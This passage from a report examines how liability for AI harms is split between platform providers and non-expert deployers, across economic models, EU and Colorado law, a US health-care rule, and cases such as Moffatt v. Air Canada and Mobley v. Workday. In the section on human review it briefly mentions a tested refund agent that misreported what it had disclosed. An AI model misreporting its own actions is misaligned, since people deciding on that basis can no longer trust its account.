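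Suppose a fraudster pays a platform 300 euros a year and has a 10% chance of causing a 50,000-euro loss. Without liability, the platform loses revenue whenever it removes such a fraudster. Once it has to pay more than 3,000 euros of the loss, it has a financial reason to search for fraudsters, because its expected payment exceeds the 300-euro fee. Real platforms may also remove fraudsters to protect their reputation, which this calculation leaves out.

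Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary if harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, because those firms would then stay off the platform. Liability helps when the firms cannot pay in full, but the best level may still be less than the whole unpaid loss, since a heavily liable platform could spend too much on searching for them. Liability may even make things worse in a marketplace where buyers bear all the harm and can see the platform's efforts.

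Zennyo's *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* is less favourable to platform liability. In that model, sellers decide how much to spend on safety and spend less when the platform shares their liability. Platform liability can help or hurt consumers, and is less likely to help when the sellers cannot pay. The two models disagree because Hua and Spier's platform has to keep bad firms out, as with phishing, while Zennyo's sellers choose how careful to be, as with a lender choosing its columns. The case for platform liability is therefore stronger for fraud than for mistakes a deployer could have avoided.

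### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, studied a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a dental assistant. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
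2. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and pays for it.
4. The specialist adds more safety, adds nothing or walks away. If it walks away, neither earns anything.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its safety.

In the full version both also choose how well the product performs, but the main result appears with safety alone. Let the developer bring safety to β₀ and the specialist raise it to β₁. In the simplest case the revenue equals β₁. If the developer's share is δ, their profits are:

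Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²
Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Because cost rises with the square of the safety added, each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. With an even split, the specialist gains 0.5 per unit of safety, so it adds safety until the cost of adding more reaches 0.5 per unit. This happens at 0.25, whatever the developer did before. The developer also stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50.

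Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, just below what the product already achieves. The developer can drop its investment to zero, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit. The product becomes less safe than without the rule. The table shows the results of several rules, all with an even split.

| Rule | Developer's level, β₀ | Final safety, β₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
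|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375 the developer ignores the rule, and above 0.50 the rule raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists in this version of the game whenever the developer and specialist share the revenue. In their own calculation for a minimum of 0.49, the two renegotiate the split after the rule is introduced, and the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue while the specialist makes no profit.

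Rules on both parties can leave both better off, as in the last row. Promising each other to invest more would not achieve this. If the developer went to 0.50 without a rule binding the specialist, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer with a profit of only 0.125.

### A model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such effect in a model with one provider and several competing firms. The provider invests in safety. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee and adds its own safety training before competing for customers. The firms are fined and lose reputation when accidents happen.

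The two models differ in how the specialist reacts to a careless developer. In the game above, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, until a rule forces it to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, each firm has a target level of safety based on its losses from accidents, and it makes up any shortfall without a rule. A required minimum therefore changes nothing if it is below the target and raises safety if it is above. Whether a weak rule on deployers backfires depends largely on whether they would make up for a careless provider without the rule.

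In Tsoy's model, the provider may still invest too little, because its fees bring in only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms. The firms would gain by jointly paying it more, but they can't because they negotiate their fees separately. Having more customers helps, since each safety improvement serves them all.

In an extension of the model, shifting part of a fixed liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety unchanged, but only if each firm bargains with the provider over its fee and its own safety spending together. The provider then raises its fees to cover the added liability. In the earlier example, a provider that bore the full cost of the harm could offer 50 euros off to any deployer who made the 20-euro check. But the software cannot tell whether a deployer answered carefully, so the discount would go to everyone who clicked "yes".

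### Standard terms and deployers who cannot judge them

A club secretary who clicks "I agree" is a poor match for the specialist in either model:

| The models assume | A non-expert deployer on standard terms |
|---|---|
| The parties bargain over fees or revenue | Accepts a posted price and a contract written by the provider |
| Each knows the other's costs | Does not know what a safer database would cost |
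| The specialist sees how safe the model is before adding to it | Sees an app that appears to work |
| The specialist can buy more safety at a bearable price | Needs an expert |
| The specialist leaves if it expects to lose money | Does not know what it could owe |
| Customers reward safety, or punish accidents | Members find out after the exposure, if at all |

If a rule in Laufer and colleagues' game requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of 1.00, the developer must raise safety to about 0.29 itself, or the specialist will leave. A specialist that doesn't understand what it would lose under the rule stays anyway, so the developer can do no safety work, and the specialist loses 0.5.

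The threat to leave would be even stronger if safety cost the specialist 100 times as much as the developer, the same ratio as between the expert and the default. A minimum of 0.60 on the specialist would force the developer to reach about 0.55. Strict duties on non-experts could therefore put pressure on platform providers, but only if non-experts understood those duties and refused to sign up. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also stress that differences in power along AI supply chains affect which remedies people can get.

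### Objections to sharing the cost

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single party sees the whole supply chain, so putting the full burden on one would make it liable for things it could not know or control. They would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, does not produce a unique liability rule. It suggests making account holders responsible when they knowingly override required warnings, so a secretary who did not understand the warnings would not be responsible under this rule.

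Courts would also have to work out how much of the harm each company caused. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that this is hard when different companies supply the data, the model, the fine-tuning and the app. It points to American rules for cleaning up polluted sites, under which each company that contributed must show that it owes less. It also suggests pooled funds, like the one for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

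Shared liability also leaves victims short when the deployer cannot pay its share. Suppose a court splits the 50,000 euros evenly. The deployer pays the 10,000 it has, the provider pays 25,000 and the victim never gets the other 15,000. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from either careless party, so the provider would pay the remaining 40,000. The paper says this may slow the release of AI products but that stronger guardrails should justify the delay. A provider found slightly careless could owe nearly everything, so the proposal depends on courts not finding a provider careless just because it can pay.

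The most common objection to liability is that it discourages useful products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they joined a private oversight scheme. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) counter that lawmakers gave internet platforms immunity based on weak economic reasoning, and that automated monitoring has since made prevention more feasible. They cite Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices, which found that, on average, high liability increased demand for safer technology more than it discouraged innovation. Doctors buy medical devices with some knowledge of the risks, so the result may not apply to app builders.

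The objection is stronger for small platforms. Suppose the default in the example costs 200,000 euros to build, regardless of how many deployers use it. A provider with 10,000 deployers spends 20 euros on each, but one with 100 deployers spends 2,000, as much as the expert charges. The default is worth building only for a provider with more than 800 deployers. A smaller provider would do better to buy it from the company that supplies its databases.

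## What statutes require of each party

Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado have already divided some of these duties between platform providers and the people who build on their platforms, but the two jurisdictions treat non-experts very differently. Suppose a small hotel group has one hotel in Lyon and one in Denver, and each job it advertises attracts 200 applications. The personnel manager builds a screening tool on a no-code platform by writing instructions for a general-purpose model and uploading the job description and the CVs. The tool gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the manager interviews the top ten.

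### Why the hotel group counts as a provider

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The manager's interviews do not change this, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even if a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Act has an exception for tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. But the exception does not cover tools that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling.

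The European Commission's *Article 3* defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use", so the hotel group can be a provider without selling the tool. The group might object that the tool doesn't carry its name, or that the platform provider developed the system and the manager only wrote some instructions.

That objection probably fails because, under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The manager changed the purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that a company that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose system becomes the provider, although the underlying technology stays the same.

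Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses. A platform that bans hiring tools in its terms but offers a "CV screener" template would therefore be high-risk. The changed-purpose rule would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

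The hotel group's position would depend on what it did:

| What the hotel group does | Rule that applies | Provider in the Act's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the tool on a platform that consistently excludes hiring | Changed purpose | Hotel group |
| Builds it on a platform advertised for any use | Draft guidelines on general-purpose tools | Platform provider, and also the hotel group if its tool counts as a separate system |
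| Buys a finished hiring product and uses it as sold | None of the three | Vendor |
| Buys one and puts its own name on it | Own name | Hotel group, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Buys one and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Substantial modification, if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee it | Hotel group |

The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But if the Commission keeps this passage, platform providers will have to either give up the hiring market, by excluding that use in all their materials, or accept the duties of a high-risk provider.

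### What the platform provider still owes

When the hotel group becomes the provider of a system, the platform provider no longer has that role but must cooperate closely with the group. Under the 2026 version of Article 25, the platform provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, for example for testing. A non-expert builder could hardly get this information any other way.

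The platform provider can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. If the manager overlooks this restriction, the hotel group has a provider's duties but no right to the platform provider's help with them. Schnurr points out that it is unclear where such a restriction has to appear, or whether the platform provider must back it up with technical safeguards. For instance, the platform provider's software could recognise a batch of CVs and show the restriction then.

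The opt-out may also be incomplete. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider will get. Most free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but there is no opt-out for companies that ban high-risk uses. Schnurr therefore finds it unclear whether a platform provider that has banned hiring tools must still help as a supplier. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

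### The manager's two sets of duties

As a provider, the hotel group would have to manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, arrange human oversight, and make sure it is accurate and robust. It would also have to register the tool in an EU database and assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, which providers of hiring tools do without an outside examiner.

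A personnel manager would find the accuracy requirement especially hard to meet, since the novices in Starkova and Howley's experiment could not name a correct measure of performance. Like the lender, the hotel group has no outcome data for the people it rejected, so it cannot tell how many good candidates the tool ranked too low.

The duties of deployers, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are more manageable. The hotel group must:

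- follow the instructions for use and monitor the tool
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- check that any data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- stop using the tool and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
- keep the tool's logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the tool on them.

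If the group also used the tool on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it would have to inform them and their representatives first.

The hotel group is both provider and deployer, so it would write the instructions and then follow them, and a manager who noticed a fault would have no outside provider to report it to. If the group had bought a finished hiring product, the vendor would have written the instructions and done the assessment. The Act thus gives non-experts a strong reason to buy a tool rather than build one, which fits Microsoft's advice to start with finished products. Managers can act on that reason only if they know that building a tool makes their firm a provider.

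Breaking either set of duties can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a hotel group with a turnover of 4 million euros would risk at most 120,000 euros.

### Cases near the boundary

Schnurr's harder cases are probably more common than purpose-built ranking tools. For example, the hotel group might give all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department still ranks applicants by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and one employee has it compare candidates' experience. Schnurr considers it unclear whether these uses change the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a provider. A low threshold would turn many companies that never meant to build anything into providers, while a high one would let an employee get a ranking from a chat window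 without any of the checks that a dedicated tool needs.

Agents make the question harder because the changed-purpose rule assumes that a company chose the new purpose. An agent with access to the group's email might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, even though no one chose that purpose.

It can also be unclear whether a later change is a substantial modification, meaning one that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose. If the manager lowers the cut-off for interviews from 80 points to 60, the tool treats applicants differently although its code is the same. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing likely changes in the original assessment, but a first-time builder will rarely know which changes to expect.

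The platform provider may also replace the model that a deployer's tool runs on, as OpenAI does when it retires one. Read literally, Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, so the platform provider could become responsible for a hiring tool it does not know exists. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. A company that sells access to a model through an API is also unlikely to be able to monitor what every customer does with it.

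Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, and warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com are CERRE members and supported or advised on the series, and a narrow definition would suit companies that sell platforms. The gaps are visible in the Act's text. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

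### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The Act has separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the hotel group could become such a provider by fine-tuning a model. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance from July 2025 makes a customer the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the customer's duties cover only the modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the working threshold for a modification at a third of the computing used to train the original model.

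Suppose the manager fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 past applications. Each has 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the model goes through them three times. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The Commission's guidance uses 10²³ operations as its rough minimum for a general-purpose model. The threshold would be a third of that, or about 26,000 times what the manager would use, and higher for a model trained with more computing. A non-expert who fine-tunes a model on a company's own files will almost never cross it. The hotel group would still be the provider of the hiring tool, because that role depends on the tool's purpose.

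### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from December 2, 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules from August 2, 2028.

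One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply, so a non-expert would not have to work out what "accurate" means in law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

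Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises other changes made by the Omnibus, including new prohibitions, more enforcement power for the AI Office, and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The last may be the most useful to the hotel group, because it has to know which applicants are disabled to check whether the tool marks them down, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information.

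As first adopted, the Act largely exempted high-risk systems already in use when the rules were to start, unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption's cutoff moves to the new start date, a manager who builds the tool now and never significantly changes its design could stay exempt from the high-risk rules indefinitely.

### Compensation for injuries

The AI Act provides for fines but gives a rejected applicant no right to damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation, but only for certain harms and only for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that day to write it into national law. If a state is late, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company.

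The directive expressly treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or puts their name on it. People without technical knowledge are not exempt. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The applicant therefore could not use the directive to recover wages from a job they missed out on because of the tool, or to claim for discrimination. A claim can include lost earnings that result from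 an injury.

The tennis club's members could not use it for their exposed phone numbers either. They would rely on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which requires both the club and any company handling data on its behalf to secure that data. People can claim compensation from whichever of them broke the law's rules.

The directive would matter more if a children's clinic built an app that told parents how much fever medicine to give. Suppose the app reads an age of eight months as eight years and a baby is harmed. The parents would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order the clinic and the platform provider to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if:

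- a defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the parents only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

If both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the parents can collect the whole sum from either. The clinic is a manufacturer because it had the app developed and offers it under its own name. The platform provider might also be a manufacturer, or the maker of a faulty component. A component maker can avoid liability if the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer, so the platform provider would probably argue that the clinic's request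 caused the defect. The audit by Deng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that defence, because they traced few of the security flaws to users' instructions.

Contract terms cannot reduce what the injured person is owed, so Lovable's "as is" clause and liability cap would not bind the parents. They could still limit what the clinic later recovers from Lovable, because national law governs that dispute. A clinic that paid the parents in full might recover no more than the price of a year's subscription.

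### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state AI law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature delayed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

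Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, so the 2024 law that the lawsuit challenged never took effect. The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education or essential public services, and applies to decisions from January 1, 2027.

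The hotel group's tool is covered because it ranks people for jobs. Colorado's law is clearer than the EU's about the borderline case of an assistant that summarises CVs for a human reader. Such an assistant falls outside Colorado's law unless it also produces a score, ranking or recommendation that influences the decision.

The AI Act gives the hotel group the heavier role, but the Colorado law does not. Under the Colorado law, a "developer" makes or sells technology the law covers, while a company that builds a tool only for internal use is just a deployer. The platform provider is a developer if it markets its product for hiring, but not if a customer built the provider's component into a hiring tool without the provider's knowledge, or if an unrelated customer changed the product's intended use. If the platform is general-purpose, the hotel group may be the only company with duties under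 the law.

The group's duties are mostly to give notice. It must tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool, and can do so with a prominent notice on the application page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain the applicant's rights. If 200 people apply for an opening and ten get interviews, the group must send 190 of these messages. Applicants can have incorrect personal data corrected and can ask for a human review as far as is commercially reasonable. The group must keep records for three years.

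The human review is the hardest part for a non-expert. The reviewer must look at the original evidence, such as the CV, rather than simply defer to the score, and must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. A developer must supply documentation that helps with this only if the product was meant for such decisions. A manager who used a general-purpose model could ask it to explain a score, but the explanation may be wrong, as when the refund agent in the Singapore and South Korean tests misreported what it had disclosed.

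### Who pays for discrimination in Colorado

Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws still apply. If a rejected applicant sues under them, the court divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. Some of the economic models support this kind of sharing. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. The AI statute does not create joint and several liability but leaves it in place where existing law allows it, although Davis Polk reads the statute as ruling it out.

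The law also voids indemnities for a company's own discriminatory acts. A platform provider that sells a hiring tool could not use its standard indemnity to shift its share of the liability to the hotel group. The indemnity can stand if the provider never intended its product for hiring and has met its disclosure duties. A general-purpose platform that rules out use in hiring therefore avoids liability under this part of the law and keeps its contractual protection.

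Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice and record-keeping duties. Until 2030, a company in most cases first gets 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it needs two-fifths of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department will probably depend on complaints to find violations, and applicants can complain only if they know that a tool scored them.

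### The argument over the change

The change had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. A working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates proposed it after industry and the White House objected to the breadth of the 2024 duties. Non-experts also have reason to welcome the new law, because a personnel manager can post a notice and reread a CV but would struggle to write a useful impact assessment. The 2024 law exempted many firms with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments, but not those that trained a system on their own data, as users of automated model builders do.

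The case against the change is that notices come too late to prevent harm. Under the 2024 law, a developer that could foresee discrimination had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Now it must describe the known risks and can leave the rest to the deployer. Rejected applicants also get less information, which makes it harder for them to spot a mistake or prove discrimination. The old law required that they be told the main reasons for a decision, while the new one requires only a description of the decision and the tool's role. The new law is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that "relate to" access to a job or service. The old one covered only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

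The law's details are not yet final. The attorney general published draft rules on August 11, 2026, took comments until at least October 26, and must adopt rules on rejection notices and human review by January 1. The signed text does not require the rules to be complete for the law to take effect on that date, although Davis Polk writes that the law takes effect only if they are.

### A duty on American health-care bodies

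Colorado exempts most health-care organisations from its notice rules, except for decisions about their own staff and job applicants. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding, and covers any tool that supports decisions about patient care, from a paper flowchart to an AI model. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender identity provisions but left the duty to check tools for the other characteristics in place.

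The duty falls on the health-care body, whether it bought the tool or built it. A clinic manager who makes an app to rank patients for appointments would be responsible for checking it. When the health department issued the rule, it said that what counts as reasonable would depend partly on the organisation's size and what the developer had disclosed.

Checking a list of inputs is easy but can miss the most serious problem. The hospital cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was racially biased even though it did not use race as an input. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but to find the bias, a hospital would have to compare the health of patients of different races who had the same score.

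### The four regimes compared

| Law | Who answers | For what | What a non-expert builder must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Whoever builds the system or gives it a high-risk purpose, and whoever uses it | Meeting safety requirements, on pain of fines | Assess, document and register the tool; oversee it; keep logs; inform the people affected | December 2, 2027, for hiring tools |
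| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, the company whose name is on the product, and makers of faulty components | Injury, damage to private property and loss of private data | Nothing in advance, but pay compensation if a defect causes harm | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, and developers for the uses they intended | Notices, and a share of the damages for discrimination | Post a notice, explain rejections within 30 days, offer human review, keep records for three years | January 1, 2027 |
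| US health-care rule | Health-care bodies that receive federal funding | Discrimination through tools for patient care | Find tools that use characteristics such as race or age, and reduce the risk | May 2025 |

The first three have no enforcement record because none of them has started to apply to the systems discussed here, so any claim about their effect on platform providers is a prediction from the text. Colorado will produce some of the first evidence. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions and chances to correct a violation went to developers and how many to deployers.

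## Court rulings and a mock-jury experiment

While the new statutes are not yet in effect, people who say that AI systems harmed them have been suing under older laws on negligence, discrimination and defective products. In three of these disputes, a company supplied the system and someone else set it up or used it, and the claimant sued only one of them.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which rules out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied on November 17,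 but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in giving it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest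 and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

No supplier of the chatbot took part in the Air Canada case. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision gives other businesses little guidance on what reasonable care would involve. The decision also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, which relied on its terms but never submitted them.

The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and in a message to fellow lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis superficial. But its reasoning would apply easily to a letting agent whose assistant misstates the notice period. If a tenant relied on the agent's own website, a court could hold the agent liable without asking who built the assistant. The agent could then try to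 recover the money from the platform provider, but a claim for a few hundred dollars would probably cost more to bring than the agent could win.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case as part of a broader argument about AI agents. They say that a deployer cannot excuse itself because its agent behaved unpredictably, since published incidents have made such harm foreseeable. They extend the argument to directors who did not know that their staff were using agents, because directors ought to find out. This is reasonable for a company with a board and a legal department, but harder to apply to a tennis club whose secretary has probably never read about such an incident.

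### A software vendor and the employers it serves

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software. He says all of them turned him down, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

American law forbids employers to discriminate by race, age or disability, and it counts an employer's "agent" as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let this theory proceed, though at that stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not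 adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also found no adequate claim of intentional discrimination. That left claims of disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

Lin used a hypothetical case to explain why the law needs to reach agents. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know about the screening. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, Lin wrote, apparently nobody would be.

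Her reasoning gives a rough test for other suppliers. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. A platform whose general-purpose model scores CVs also does more than apply fixed criteria. But the hotel group's manager in the earlier example wrote the instructions and may never have told the platform provider that the tool was for hiring. It is hard to argue that the group delegated hiring to a company that did not know about it, and the 2024 ruling does not cover such a case.

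In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she refused in June 2026 to dismiss most of the newer claims. One is that the software can treat gaps in someone's work history as a sign of disability or illness. Checking for a column called "disability" would miss this kind of inference. Lin also held that California's anti-discrimination law could cover applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. The same reasoning could expose the many other platform providers based in California to the state's law, wherever their customers are.

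Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools consider only qualifications. It has also argued, according to HR Dive, that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

In its latest filings, on November 10, 2026, Workday relies heavily on its customers' role in hiring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says its own role could be judged only job by job, because each employer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features, configures them, and has its own recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

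The comparison between employers is weak evidence. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the two groups could give similar accounts even if their rejection rates differed. The effect of age cannot yet be tested directly either, because the data that the applicants' lawyers obtained do not include ages.

The argument about configuration is stronger. If Lin accepts it, applicants might have to sue separately over each employer's use of the software, which few could afford to do over one lost job. The argument would help other platform providers even more than Workday, because a provider whose customers write all their own instructions could say that its role varies even more from one customer to the next. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and because the employers are not defendants, a verdict against Workday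 would not determine how much of the blame is theirs.

### Chatbots that users wrote

Character.AI lets users write a description of a character and publish it as a chatbot for others to talk to. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had taken his own life that February at age 14. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. ABC17 News lists the defendants as Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, but no user who had written a character.

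Garcia's lawyers argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction could help divide responsibility between platform and creator. A user may choose a character's name and personality, but the company decides whether to check ages, limit hours of use or interrupt a conversation about self-harm. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, so a company further up the supply chain had to defend itself too.

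Garcia's case never reached a jury. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The agreement also covers four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and its terms are not public. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*), and that period ended in April.

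A settlement is not a finding of fault, so it remains undecided whether a platform provider is liable for harm from a chatbot that a user wrote. Hobbyist creators would be poor targets for a lawsuit because they may be anonymous and are unlikely to have enough money to compensate a family.

### Deployers against their own platforms

| Dispute | Who had to defend the claim | Who was not a defendant | Position in December 2026 |
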